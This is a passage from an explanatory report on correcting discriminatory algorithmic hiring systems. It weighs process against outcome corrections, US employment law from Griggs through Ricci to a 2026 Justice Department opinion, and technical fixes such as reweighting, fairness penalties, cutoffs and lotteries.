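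The target also covers a percentage of advertisements, whatever their size. For race, Meta could leave out 19% of the larger ones. Imana and colleagues calculated from a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements that the largest 19% could account for 78.9% of all views. The terms would permit Meta to leave these out, but the researchers do not report that it did.

An employer can game a process correction too, by announcing a new procedure that changes nothing. The sensible response is to treat outcome figures as a reason to open an inquiry, but not as enough to close it. This concedes something to those who favor aiming for equal outcomes, since it makes results part of the correction.

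### The case for correcting outcomes

Supporters of outcome correction rely on three premises of their own:

1. Tests of a process miss hidden bias.
2. Past exclusion has shaped the inputs that look neutral.
3. Only results can show that a correction worked.

They conclude that the employer should set the result first and keep changing the process until it gets there.

Good evidence supports the first premise, including the blind spots of paired tests and of the diagnostic program that Roy and colleagues built. *Equal Protection and Disparate Impact* (Primus, 2003) describes one reading of disparate impact law as a way to detect discriminatory states of mind that nobody admits to, which makes an unexplained gap a clue that such a state of mind exists.

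But the clue can mislead, as in the warehouse and office example, where the whole gap came from the jobs that people applied for. A target of equal rates would have treated that gap as bias. A supporter of the target can answer that the employer holds the records, so it should have to explain the gap. US courts take roughly this approach. Once a plaintiff proves a significant disparity, the employer must show that its requirement relates to the job. This is a strong argument for a duty to explain, but it doesn't establish a duty to equalize rates, because an employer can fulfill the first duty by giving a good explanation.

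The second premise depends on a different reading of the law, in which disparate impact rules address the lasting effects of past discrimination. Primus warns that reducing those rules to a search for hidden bias would make them easier to defend in court, but would end what remains of their role in addressing inherited racial hierarchy. The legal scholar Owen Fiss had already gone further in 1976 with his "group disadvantaging principle", under which courts would read the constitutional guarantee of equal protection as forbidding laws that harm the status of a disadvantaged group.

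The main objection is that the correction disadvantages people who had no part in the exclusion. If the employer moves 40 hires from group A to group B, 40 applicants from group A miss out on jobs they would otherwise have gotten. *The AI Fairness Myth* (2025), a position paper in favor of preferential treatment, replies that algorithms inherit historical bias unless somebody intervenes, so preference is a corrective measure and not a favor. That argument explains why group B has a claim to a remedy, but not why those 40 applicants should lose jobs to provide it.

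Two better replies are for the employer to bear the cost itself, by adding jobs or paying for recruitment and training, or to limit the preference to remedying harm it caused. Ho and Xiang favor the second approach for public bodies, drawing on court decisions about government contracts that allowed explicit race-based remedies for an institution's own past discrimination. They accept that this leaves out most of the harm caused by society as a whole.

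Meta's system is also the best evidence for the third premise. Meta voluntarily extended it from housing to job and credit advertisements. Imana and colleagues ran the same hair-product advertisement, which they expected to reach mostly Black women, under different labels. When they labeled it as housing, 43–44% of its views came from Black users, close to their estimated 42% share of the eligible audience. When they labeled it as employment or credit, the figure was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% without any label. Someone who read Meta's description would have expected the system to perform the same in all three areas, and could have learned otherwise only from the results.

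Results can also improve for unrelated reasons, as they may have at Barcelona Activa. Imana and colleagues controlled for this by running each advertisement with and without the system at the same time. An employer can similarly compare corrected and uncorrected scores for the same applicants. An equal total can also hide a discriminatory step, which is a harder problem.

### A balanced total in *Connecticut v. Teal*

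That was the issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Four Black employees of a Connecticut state agency were working as provisional supervisors and first had to pass a written exam to keep the posts. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The four employees failed and sued.

About a month before the trial, the state promoted people from the list of those who had passed, using what an appeals court called an affirmative-action program. It promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The state argued that this overall result, the "bottom line," was a complete defense. *Appearance of Justice and the Bottom Line Defense* (Lasker, 1990) reports that most federal courts that had considered such a defense had accepted it.

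The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. Brennan wrote for the majority that the statute protects the individual employee, so an employer cannot excuse discrimination against some members of a group by treating other members well. The state could still try to defend the exam as lawful by showing that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

Justice Powell's dissent accused the plaintiffs of inconsistency because they used the group's exam results to prove their case but argued that the state could not use the group's final results. Powell also predicted that public employers who could not afford to validate their tests would turn to "simple quota hiring".

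Powell was right that disparate impact is a claim about groups. But the pass rates measure the exam's effect on the people who took it, whereas the promotion rates also reflect later decisions that favored other people and did nothing for the four who failed. Powell's prediction about quotas is more troubling, because balancing the totals is still an easy way to look fair even when it is no defense.

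The invented employer in the stage-by-stage example could easily repeat Connecticut's mistake. In that example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B scored above the cutoff. Suppose the employer keeps the model and tells managers to hire 260 people from A and 130 from B. The final hiring rates would be equal, but the 300 people in group B who scored below the cutoff would have the same complaint as the four employees in Connecticut. Group A's candidates would have a complaint too, because managers would be hiring 43% of those who passed, compared with 65% in group B.

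### Levelling down

Cutting group A's hires to 180 is an example of *levelling down*, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group, or everyone, worse off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) find levelling down in many of the methods that engineers use to make models fair. This is partly because a rule requiring two rates to be equal is satisfied whether both are 30%, 18% or zero. A cancer-screening model could meet such a rule by missing more cancers in the group it had served well, without finding any more in the other group.

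Even a rule about errors can have this effect. One common rule, *equalized odds*, requires a model to be right about good candidates equally often in every group, and wrong about poor candidates equally often. If the inputs are less informative about group B, adjusting the cutoffs cannot make the model better at telling B's good candidates from its poor ones, so the adjustment can meet the rule only by making decisions about A less accurate. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that cutoff adjustments met the constraint in this way. Performance fell by a similar amount in every group, so an audit could report a real gain in fairness from a model that had become worse for everyone. The paper also found a hidden loss of this kind in 55% of comparisons between ordinary models that differed only in their random starting point, so an auditor needs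 that baseline before attributing a loss to the fairness method.

Imana and colleagues tested for levelling down in Meta's system by running 36 pairs of real advertisements, one with the system and one without, each for a day on a $20 budget. The system did what the agreement required. In all 18 tests for race, the racial mix of views was more than 10% off target without the system and less than 10% off with it. But the advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. In four of the six tests with the hair-product advertisement, both groups saw less of it. Six tests is a small sample, and the researchers had to infer race from location. Still, when they split an advertiser's budget between groups instead, they reached more people in every group than Meta's method did, and at a lower cost, so the loss came from how Meta had designed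 the correction.

Several writers propose a floor to prevent this. Mittelstadt and colleagues would require a minimum rate of good results for every group, which they call "levelling up". *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) adds a no-harm condition to the usual measures of group fairness. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equal expected benefit with a separate baseline for each group, set at the benefit that group would have had without a fairness requirement.

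A floor works well where a better design can help everyone, as in diagnosis or advertising, but badly when the number of jobs is fixed. If the hypothetical employer has 390 openings and must hire at least 300 people from group A, it can never hire more than 90 from group B, so the only correction that meets the floor is the one that adds 60 jobs.

Whether a drop in group A's hires is unjust depends on whether the baseline was fair. If group A got some of its 300 hires because the model wrongly marked down its competitors, it has no claim to the same number after the repair. The objection to levelling down applies to losses that benefit nobody, so it doesn't apply when a group loses an unfair advantage.

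### What the public considers fair

An employer will have to explain its correction to staff and applicants, whose reactions may depend on their politics. *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization* (Siegel, 2011) finds that some of the Supreme Court's swing Justices decided cases about race-conscious remedies partly out of concern about social division.

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) tested those reactions with 1,193 US residents. Of these, 598 read about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interviews, and 595 read about one that recommends defendants for bail. Each person saw one of four versions. The "affirmative" algorithm favored historically marginalized groups among people with similar records, the "discriminatory" one favored historically privileged groups, and the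 "fair" one treated similar people alike. A control version left this information out. Separately, about a third of the participants first read two paragraphs on the history of discrimination.

On a fairness scale from 0 to 6, the fair hiring algorithm scored 1.22 points higher than the affirmative one and 2.11 points higher than the discriminatory one. The affirmative algorithm scored 0.55 points below the control. For bail, the fair algorithm scored 1.99 points higher than the affirmative one, and the difference between the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms was small enough to be due to chance. Reading about past discrimination did not measurably change the scores in either setting.

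Lima and colleagues conclude that liberals viewed the affirmative hiring algorithm as positively as the fair one, while conservatives thought it as unfair as the discriminatory one. Their estimates support the claim about conservatives better than the one about liberals. On a seven-point scale, average support was 0.94 points higher for the fair algorithm than for the affirmative one, and this gap shrank by only about 0.14 points for each step toward the liberal end of a five-point political scale. Even the most liberal participants would therefore have favored the fair algorithm by roughly 0.7 points. For bail, opinions divided more clearly by race, with non-white participants rating the affirmative algorithm more favorably than white participants did.

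These results suggest that an employer will find a process correction easier to defend in public. They are weaker evidence about remedies for proven discrimination, because no participant read about an employer that had harmed a group and was now making up for it. The popularity of a correction also doesn't determine what the employer owes.

### Which causes favor which aim

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the principles behind the two kinds of fairness need not conflict, and that the choice of measure should depend on where the unfairness comes from. It also helps to consider the source of the unfairness when choosing a correction.

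There is a stronger case for correcting the process when the employer can identify and remove the fault, whether it is an explicit rule, a proxy that adds nothing, a faulty measurement or a biased prediction target. In the health-risk software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, aiming for equal selection rates would have missed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the people in the study but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so they were already selected at a higher rate than other patients. The corrected share was 46.5%, a figure nobody could have chosen in advance.

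When nobody can find the cause of a disparity, as at Barcelona Activa, the organization has to give more weight to results. It can replace the whole step and decide how large a gap between groups will trigger a new review. This trigger doesn't require anyone to select by group, and better records should eventually make it less important.

The case for a numerical outcome is strongest when the employer's own past exclusion produced the gap. If a company kept group B out of certain jobs for years and now requires experience in those jobs, that requirement will continue the exclusion even if it applies equally to everyone. Principles of corrective and distributive justice then both support a numerical outcome, at least up to the size of the harm the company caused. The Supreme Court's *Ricci* decision and a 2026 Justice Department opinion bear on the separate question of whether a US employer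 may then select by race.

The case for equalizing outcomes is weakest when the gap comes from schools or other employers and the requirement behind it, such as a license, is necessary for the job. Shifting jobs between groups to close the gap would then disadvantage some of this year's applicants for a wrong that neither they nor the employer committed. The employer can still recruit more widely or help people get the license, which enlarges the pool of qualified applicants without taking a job from anyone.

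Sometimes several selection procedures work equally well. For example, two cutoffs might predict job performance with about the same accuracy, but one admits far more people from group B. The employer loses little or no accuracy by choosing the cutoff with the smaller gap in selection rates, and supporters of equal outcomes and of a sound process can both accept that choice.

Back pay for people the old model wrongly rejected depends on how many of them would have been hired, so even an employer that refuses to set any hiring targets has to estimate that outcome.

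## What US employment law allows a corrector to do

US law limits how the invented employer can pursue whichever aim it chooses. The main federal statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, bars employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It forbids both disparate treatment and unjustified disparate impact. If the employer keeps the model, rejected applicants from group B can sue over the disparate impact, but if it moves 40 jobs from group A to group B, the people in group A who miss out can sue for disparate treatment. The second suit may cost more per person, because Title VII plaintiffs can get compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination.

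New Haven, Connecticut, faced both kinds of suit over its 2003 promotion exams. A group of mostly white firefighters sued after the city discarded the results, and they won in the Supreme Court in 2009. Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, then sued over the exams' disparate impact, and in 2011 a federal appeals court let his case go ahead.

### The three-step test for disparate impact

The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case about diplomas and aptitude tests. Congress wrote the theory into the statute in 1991. A case now has three steps:

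1. The plaintiff must prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

In the earlier example of a 40-hire gap, 15 hires were lost to the penalty for breaks in employment and 25 to the license requirement. The plaintiff has to challenge the penalty and the license requirement separately if the evidence can separate their effects. If it can't, which is likely with an opaque model, Title VII lets the plaintiff treat the whole decision process as one practice.

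At the second step, the employer can probably defend the license by pointing to the work itself. The penalty needs other evidence, such as a *validation study* that compares applicants' scores with how well they later did the job. A study showing that the model agrees with past recruiters would be weak evidence, since the recruiters may have made the same mistake. At the third step, the plaintiff could offer a version of the model that drops the penalty and predicts performance equally well.

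### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

In New Haven, 118 firefighters took the exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white rate, and the Hispanic pass rate was 0.34 times the white rate. Promotions went by exam rank, and no Black candidate scored high enough for any of the 15 vacancies.

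The city feared a disparate impact suit and refused to use the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the city had committed disparate treatment by discarding the results because of the successful candidates' race.

The Court still allows an employer to take such a step if it has a *strong basis in evidence* for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The pass rates alone did not meet this standard, because they covered only the first step of the disparate-impact test. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had rejected an equally valid alternative, and it had neither. Its consultant had analyzed the officers' jobs in detail before writing the questions. One witness had suggested giving more weight to the oral exam, but nobody had shown that this would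 identify good officers equally well.

In dissent, Justice Ginsburg proposed a lower standard, under which an employer would need only good cause to think that a test could not survive a business necessity challenge. She warned that under the majority's rule, an employer that dropped a dubious test could expect expensive litigation. To satisfy *Ricci*, an employer must gather much of the evidence that a plaintiff would use against it.

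The majority distinguished redesigning a test from discarding its results. Before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Once candidates have taken the test under announced rules, they can legitimately expect the employer not to throw out their results because of race.

A hiring model runs continuously, so each repair comes after one group of applicants and before the next. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in 2017 that *Ricci* therefore allows an employer to audit a model and revise it for future use. On this reading, the invented employer can change its model for next month's applicants much more safely than it can cancel last month's job offers. Applicants whom the old model has scored but the employer has not yet hired or rejected are in roughly the position of the New Haven firefighters. Their claim may be weaker,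 since uploading a résumé takes less effort than months of study, but the employer would be wise to have a strong basis in evidence before rescoring them because of a racial gap.

The employer's reason for a correction also matters legally. If the employer finds that a software error erased everyone's part-time experience, it can fix the error and rescore all applicants because the scores were wrong. Rescoring them to reach a preferred racial balance is different, even if it leads to the same hires.

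### The ban on adjusting scores by group

In the 1980s, the federal employment service reported many applicants' aptitude scores as percentiles within their own racial group. A Black applicant and a white applicant who were each at the 60th percentile of their own group received the same reported score, even if their raw scores differed. Congress ended this practice, known as *race norming*, in 1991. Title VII, at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" of employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

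If the invented employer's cutoff is 70, it therefore cannot lower the cutoff to 64 for group B or add six points to that group's scores. The provision has no exception for good motives. The main uncertainty is what counts as a test and what counts as altering its results. The online games that pymetrics used look like tests, but a résumé-ranking program is a less obvious case.

It is harder to say whether the law allows corrections made during training. A developer can add a training penalty for large gaps between groups. The finished model applies one formula to everybody and does not need group membership as an input. Some argue that this alters no results, because no applicant has a score until training ends, and two people with identical applications will get the same score. Others argue that the developer chose the formula for its racial effects, and that building the adjustment into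 the weights should not make it lawful.

*Hayden v. County of Nassau*, a federal appeals court decision from 1999, favors the first side. Over 25,000 people took a police exam with 25 sections, and the county scored only nine sections, chosen partly to reduce the exam's disparate impact. The court found no violation because the county scored everyone on the same nine sections. But the decision came ten years before *Ricci*, and the county was acting under an agreement with the Justice Department.

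*Ricci* gives the other side some support. One suggestion in New Haven was *banding*, which treats scores within a narrow range as equal. The Court stated that the city would have violated the 1991 ban if it had adopted bands after seeing the results to make minority candidates' scores appear higher. Timing and purpose can therefore matter even when the same bands apply to everyone.

The better reading of the law allows an employer to compare a model's effects by group during training, if the employer finishes training before use and applies the model uniformly. Under the third step of the disparate impact test, employers are expected to adopt better alternatives, which they cannot find without such comparisons. A model that takes race as an input and scores each group by a different formula is much closer to what Congress banned.

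### The Justice Department's 2026 opinion

The Justice Department and the EEOC dropped disparate impact from their enforcement after a 2025 executive order, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, then asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies, whether the EEOC's reading of the law was constitutional. On June 9, 2026, the office answered no in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

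The office starts from the rule that the government may not discriminate by race or push others to do so. It reasons that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who can be held liable for such gaps will make decisions by race to protect themselves, and the government will have caused that discrimination. The office therefore reads Title VII as using disparate impact only to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a voting-rights law in a similar way.

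The opinion places three limits on disparate impact claims:

- **Business necessity.** An employer needs to show only that its practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumptively job-related.
- **Causation.** The plaintiff must tie the disparity to a specific practice, starting with the complaint.
- **Alternatives.** The plaintiff must prove that another practice has less disparate impact and works equally well, with cost taken into account. A reasonable doubt about cost or effectiveness favors the employer.

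Under these limits, the hypothetical employer might defend its penalty for breaks in employment simply by arguing that recent experience is useful, rather than proving the connection to the job as the usual test requires.

The office also attacked two sets of EEOC guidelines. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule, explain how to validate a test that has an adverse impact. The office counted 34 "essential" items that an employer must document in a study linking scores to job performance, and argued that such burdens encourage employers to avoid disparities by hiring according to race. The 1979 guidelines allowed an employer to take voluntary affirmative action if it had a "reasonable basis" for doing so, even without establishing a violation of Title VII. The office pointed out that *Ricci* requires stronger evidence.

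### Replies to the opinion

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes a rebuttal that former EEOC leaders published on July 1. They argue that Title VII has always covered more than intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the office relied on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other Justice joined. They also warn that the office's opinion would let employers use AI screening tools without checking that the tools measure anything the job requires.

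One of those leaders, the former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows, disputes the claim that the law pushes employers to favor some groups. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that the law forbids disparate impact only when it is unjustified, and that it protects people of every race and sex. She cites a trucking company that rejected women because of a test it could not link to the job, although many of them had already done such work successfully. The EEOC obtained a settlement in 2021.

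The former leaders add that the office offered no evidence of pressure on employers. New Haven discarded its exam results under such pressure, but one case doesn't show that most employers react that way, and *Ricci* now gives them a strong reason not to.

The presumption that tests are job-related is the weakest part of the opinion. In 1991, Congress required employers to prove business necessity, overriding a 1989 decision that had left the burden of proof with the plaintiff. A presumption in the employer's favor largely reverses that choice. *Griggs* also weighs against the presumption, because the Supreme Court found Duke Power liable even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The causation limit has firmer support, because the 1991 statute requires the plaintiff to identify a particular practice in most cases, and the Court stressed causation again in a 2015 housing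 case.

In the opinion, the office argues that even a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Taken literally, this could cover an employer that repairs a model by picking the fairer of two equally accurate replacements. But the office also treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative as grounds for inferring discrimination, and it can hardly condemn both adopting the fairer model and refusing to. An employer can reduce the risk by recording the job-related reasons for its new model.

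### What the EEOC has changed since June

The EEOC voted on June 29 to rescind its 1979 affirmative action guidelines, saying that they conflicted with Title VII and later Supreme Court decisions (EEOC, 2026). Employers that followed the guidelines had been able to claim good-faith reliance on them as a defense. That defense is no longer available for actions taken after the rescission (DirectEmployers, 2026). On October 28, the EEOC also rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, effective immediately.

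In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending a source of data for investigators, the annual reports in which large employers break down their workforces by race and sex. On December 8, it voted two to one to end them, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Lucas argued that companies had misused the data to set diversity targets and that the agency could still subpoena figures when it needed them. Kalpana Kotagal, the dissenting commissioner, replied that discrimination would become harder to prove.

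The Uniform Guidelines have lasted longer at the EEOC than elsewhere. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to them from its hiring regulations, citing the June opinion. The Labor Department rescinded the contractor rules containing its copy, effective October 26, as HR Daily Advisor's *DOL Guts OFCCP Regulations* (2026) describes. The EEOC planned to issue a final rescission in November, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By October, the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. No final rule had appeared by early December, so the guidelines were still formally in place.

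If the EEOC completes the rescission, employers will lose an official method for proving that a test is job-related, but they will still have to prove it when a plaintiff shows a disparate impact. The four-fifths rule will also lose its official status at the EEOC, but the rule was never in the statute, and courts can still consider impact ratios and significance tests. The National Law Review notes that courts may still find the guidelines' validation principles persuasive, and advises employers to keep their validation records.

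### The law that remains

The June opinion changed neither Title VII nor the Supreme Court's decisions. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only the EEOC, which requested it, although OPM's response shows that other agencies may follow it. The Justice Department told businesses that using aptitude tests and background checks would not violate Title VII merely because groups' results differ, but that assurance doesn't bind a judge in a private lawsuit. In a joint explainer reprinted in Ms. Magazine's *Another Blow to Women's Equality at Work* (2026), seven civil rights organizations warn that employers follow the opinion at their own risk.

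A rejected applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, but can then go to court even if the agency declines to act. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, told Bloomberg Government that courts are unlikely to hear many disputes over current decisions before President Trump's term ends. The opinion also does not affect disparate impact claims under the separate federal age discrimination law, so it does not help the invented employer with a gap affecting applicants over 55.

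State law can demand more than federal law. Several states have rules that cover automated hiring:

- **Illinois:** since January 1, 2026, employers may not use AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, or use zip codes as a proxy for those groups. They must also tell people when they use AI for such decisions.
- **California:** regulations in force since October 1, 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. Courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias, and how well.
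- **New Jersey:** rules adopted in December 2025 set out the state's disparate impact standard and apply it to automated hiring tools.

New York City's yearly audit requirement also applies. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but postponed it in 2025, so employers there need to check which version is in force. None of these laws can authorize a correction that Title VII forbids, because Title VII overrides state laws that permit or require unlawful discrimination.

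### Proposals for a lawful correction

Deven Desai, Swati Gupta and Jad Salem argue in *Using Algorithms to Tame Discrimination* (2023) that, because every score is uncertain, an employer should not rank one candidate above another when the evidence cannot support that ranking. Suppose two applicants score 84 and 81, and each score could be wrong by 5 points. Their ranges overlap, so the employer leaves them unranked relative to each other. An applicant with 70 still ranks below both. The result is a *partial order*, in which some pairs of candidates are ranked and others are not. The method can also account for evidence that an evaluation was biased against a group.

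The legal argument draws on banding, which a federal appeals court accepted in a 2001 case about Chicago firefighters. An employer has a good defense if its bands reflect real measurement error and it sets them before seeing any results. The legal risk rises if the employer gives group B wider ranges, which could look like a score adjustment, or prefers group B within a band. A lottery among the unranked candidates would avoid choosing by race, but it might leave much of the gap in place.

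AI can also search for alternatives to the challenged model by training many versions and reporting which ones predict performance equally well with a smaller gap. Such a search could provide the evidence that New Haven lacked when it discarded its exams, because it can identify a specific alternative and measure how well it works. The employer would use group data to compare models but not to score anyone. The result depends on the measure of performance, so a search that uses biased ratings may select the wrong model. If the employer finds a better alternative and keeps the old model, a plaintiff can use the record of the search, even under the Justice Department's strict third limit.

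A third argument comes from government contracting. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that set aside 30% of the value of city contracts for minority-owned businesses. Richmond had compared the few contracts these businesses received with the minority share of its population, when it should have looked at how many qualified minority-owned firms were available. The Court still allowed a narrow remedy if a city had a "strong basis in evidence" for finding discrimination, a phrase it later used in *Ricci*. Ho and Xiang propose applying this rule to algorithms, which would limit a remedy to the discrimination an institution can prove.

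For the invented employer, that would mean making up the 15 hires lost to the penalty, adding no places for the 25 lost to the license, and then ending the remedy. Even the June opinion accepts that the Supreme Court has allowed race-conscious remedies for specific past discrimination. But contracting cases apply the Constitution to governments, and a private employer must also satisfy Title VII. The employer's best support is *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), which allowed limited, temporary affirmative action in jobs that had traditionally excluded a group. Both decisions still stand. The Office of Legal Counsel mentions a possible argument that later cases have undercut them, but it bases its conclusion on the narrower ground that the 1979 guidelines encouraged employers to consider race too broadly.

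Searching for a better model is the safest of these proposals for future hiring, because it applies the same rule to every applicant. The contracting argument does more for people the employer has already harmed, but the employer must prove its own discrimination to use it. The table ranks the main corrections from lowest to highest legal risk under federal employment law as of December 2026.

| Correction | Main legal consideration | Risk |
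|---|---|---|
| Remove a rule that uses race or sex | Ends disparate treatment | Very low |
| Drop an unnecessary requirement for everyone | Supported by *Griggs* and the statute | Low |
| Recruit more widely, with openings advertised to all | Adds applicants without changing who is selected | Low |
| Before use, choose an equally accurate model with a smaller gap | Supported by *Ricci* and the third step; the 2026 opinion creates some doubt | Low to moderate |
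| Penalize group gaps during training, then apply one formula to all | Dispute over the 1991 score-adjustment ban | Moderate |
| Discard or redo results because of a racial gap | Needs a strong basis in evidence under *Ricci* | High |
| Prefer one group among candidates in the same band | Depends on *Weber* and *Johnson*, and on a narrow, temporary plan | High |
| Reserve a fixed number of jobs for a group without proven past discrimination | Disparate treatment | Very high |
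| Add points or set a different test cutoff by group | Expressly banned since 1991 | Very high |

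## Changing the model or the selection rule

Once the invented employer knows the likely cause of its gap and which corrections are legally risky, it has to change either what the model learns or how scores turn into decisions. It can change what the model learns through its features, target, data or training objective.

### Changing what the model learns

The simplest correction is to drop a feature. The employer retrains the model without it, then compares the new accuracy and selection rates with the old ones. This suits a proxy that adds no information about the job, because removing it barely reduces accuracy. It fails when the remaining features carry the same information, as the text did in the master's applications that Isley and colleagues rewrote. Dropping a feature can also widen the gap if group B did well on it.

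Testing several combinations of features reduces these risks, but 20 features allow more than a million combinations. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) points to automated methods that concentrate on the most promising combinations. If the feature stands in for something the job needs, the employer should replace it with a more direct measure. For example, a short skills test is a better measure of whether someone's skills are current than a break in employment, though the employer has to pay for every test.

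If a model accurately predicts the wrong thing, as the health-risk software did when it predicted costs, the developer can keep the inputs and train it on a different outcome. Black and colleagues describe research on models that choose which US taxpayers to audit. Predicting how much money people had failed to report, instead of whether they had failed to report any, shifted the selections away from lower-income and Black taxpayers without requiring new data.

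The loss of accuracy is hard to quantify because the old and new models predict different things. The employer has to judge both against a separate measure of what it wants. The new target may also be biased. For example, if the employer starts predicting how long people stay, and people in group B have been leaving because of a hostile manager, the new model will learn to reject people like them.

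Reweighting changes how much each past record counts in training. In a common version, a record's weight is the expected number of records with the same group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Group B had 90 hires and would have had 130 at the pooled rate of 26%, so each of those hires counts as 130/90 = 1.44. Each of group A's 300 hires counts as 260/300 = 0.87. Rejected applicants get weights of 0.90 in group B and 1.06 in group A. After weighting, both groups have a 26% hiring rate.

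Reweighting suits training data that contain biased past decisions. But if part of the gap reflects a real difference in job-related qualifications, the weights distort what the model learns and reduce its accuracy. Weighting 90 people to count as 130 also adds no information. When the problem is too few records from group B, the employer needs more of them. Black and colleagues note that companies often train on a small sample of the data they already hold, so drawing more can be cheap, and the gain in accuracy may cover the cost.

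A fairness penalty changes the objective, which is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × gap

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. Its prediction loss is the average of −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the predicted probability of a good outcome and *y* is 1 if the outcome was good and 0 if it wasn't. The gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' average *p*. The developer chooses λ, the weight on the gap.

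Suppose one model has a loss of 0.50 and a gap of 0.12, and another has a loss of 0.51 and a gap of 0.06. Training minimizes the loss plus λ times the gap. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.512 and 0.516, so training favors the first model despite its larger gap. With λ at 0.3, they are 0.536 and 0.528, so it favors the second.

A penalty is useful when many weak proxies produce the gap and there is no single feature to remove. A larger λ usually reduces accuracy more. Even if the penalty equalizes the groups' average scores, it can leave a gap in selection rates, because far fewer people in group B may clear the cutoff. Black and colleagues prefer to use group data only for comparing finished models, partly because the law on using it in training is unsettled.

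### Changing how scores become decisions

Moving the cutoff is a suitable correction when nobody has justified the current one. US employers have to use the same cutoff for every group. In the earlier example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B cleared the cutoff. Suppose a lower one would let through 80% and 68%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.67 to 0.85, but managers would have 1,140 candidates to consider instead of 800, and the additional candidates would be weaker on average if the score has any predictive value.

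The ratio improved partly just because the cutoff is lower. As a cutoff falls, both selection rates approach 100% and the ratio approaches 1, however bad the model is. In this example, people in group B were 1.5 times as likely as people in group A to be below the old cutoff, and they are 1.6 times as likely to be below the new one. If the employer still has only 390 jobs, managers may also end up rejecting the same people the model used to reject.

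A lottery is suitable when scores are too close to separate candidates. Suppose 250 applicants score clearly high enough to be hired, and another 400 with near-equal scores compete for the remaining 140 jobs. A lottery gives each of the 400 a 35% chance. If 120 of them belong to group B, that group would get 42 of those jobs on average. The lottery loses little accuracy if people at the top of this score band do no better at work than people at the bottom. The employer can check this among past hires.

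*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain and Creel, 2025) offers some support for lotteries. When qualified candidates outnumber places, many different groups would be equally good choices, but the usual practice of taking the best scores ignores this. Jain and Creel also argue that structural bias can lead every equally good model to rate some qualified people as risky. These people may score below the band, where a lottery can't help them.

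The employer has to test again after changing the selection rule. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) had language models compare equally qualified candidates. The models selected white applicants more often than Black applicants for software engineering jobs when they could decline to choose, but not when they had to pick someone. An employer that lets a model decline to choose, and settles only those ties by lottery, could therefore change the racial pattern among the candidates the model still chooses.

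The last option is to retire the tool. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the possibility of a fairer version does not excuse a fundamentally flawed algorithm, and that the best alternative may not be an algorithm. Retirement makes sense if nobody can say what the score measures or find an acceptable target. The employer loses the tool's speed and any predictive value it had. The employer can find out whether it gains anything only by comparing the replacement's selections with the old tool's on the same applications.

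### Equally accurate models that select different people

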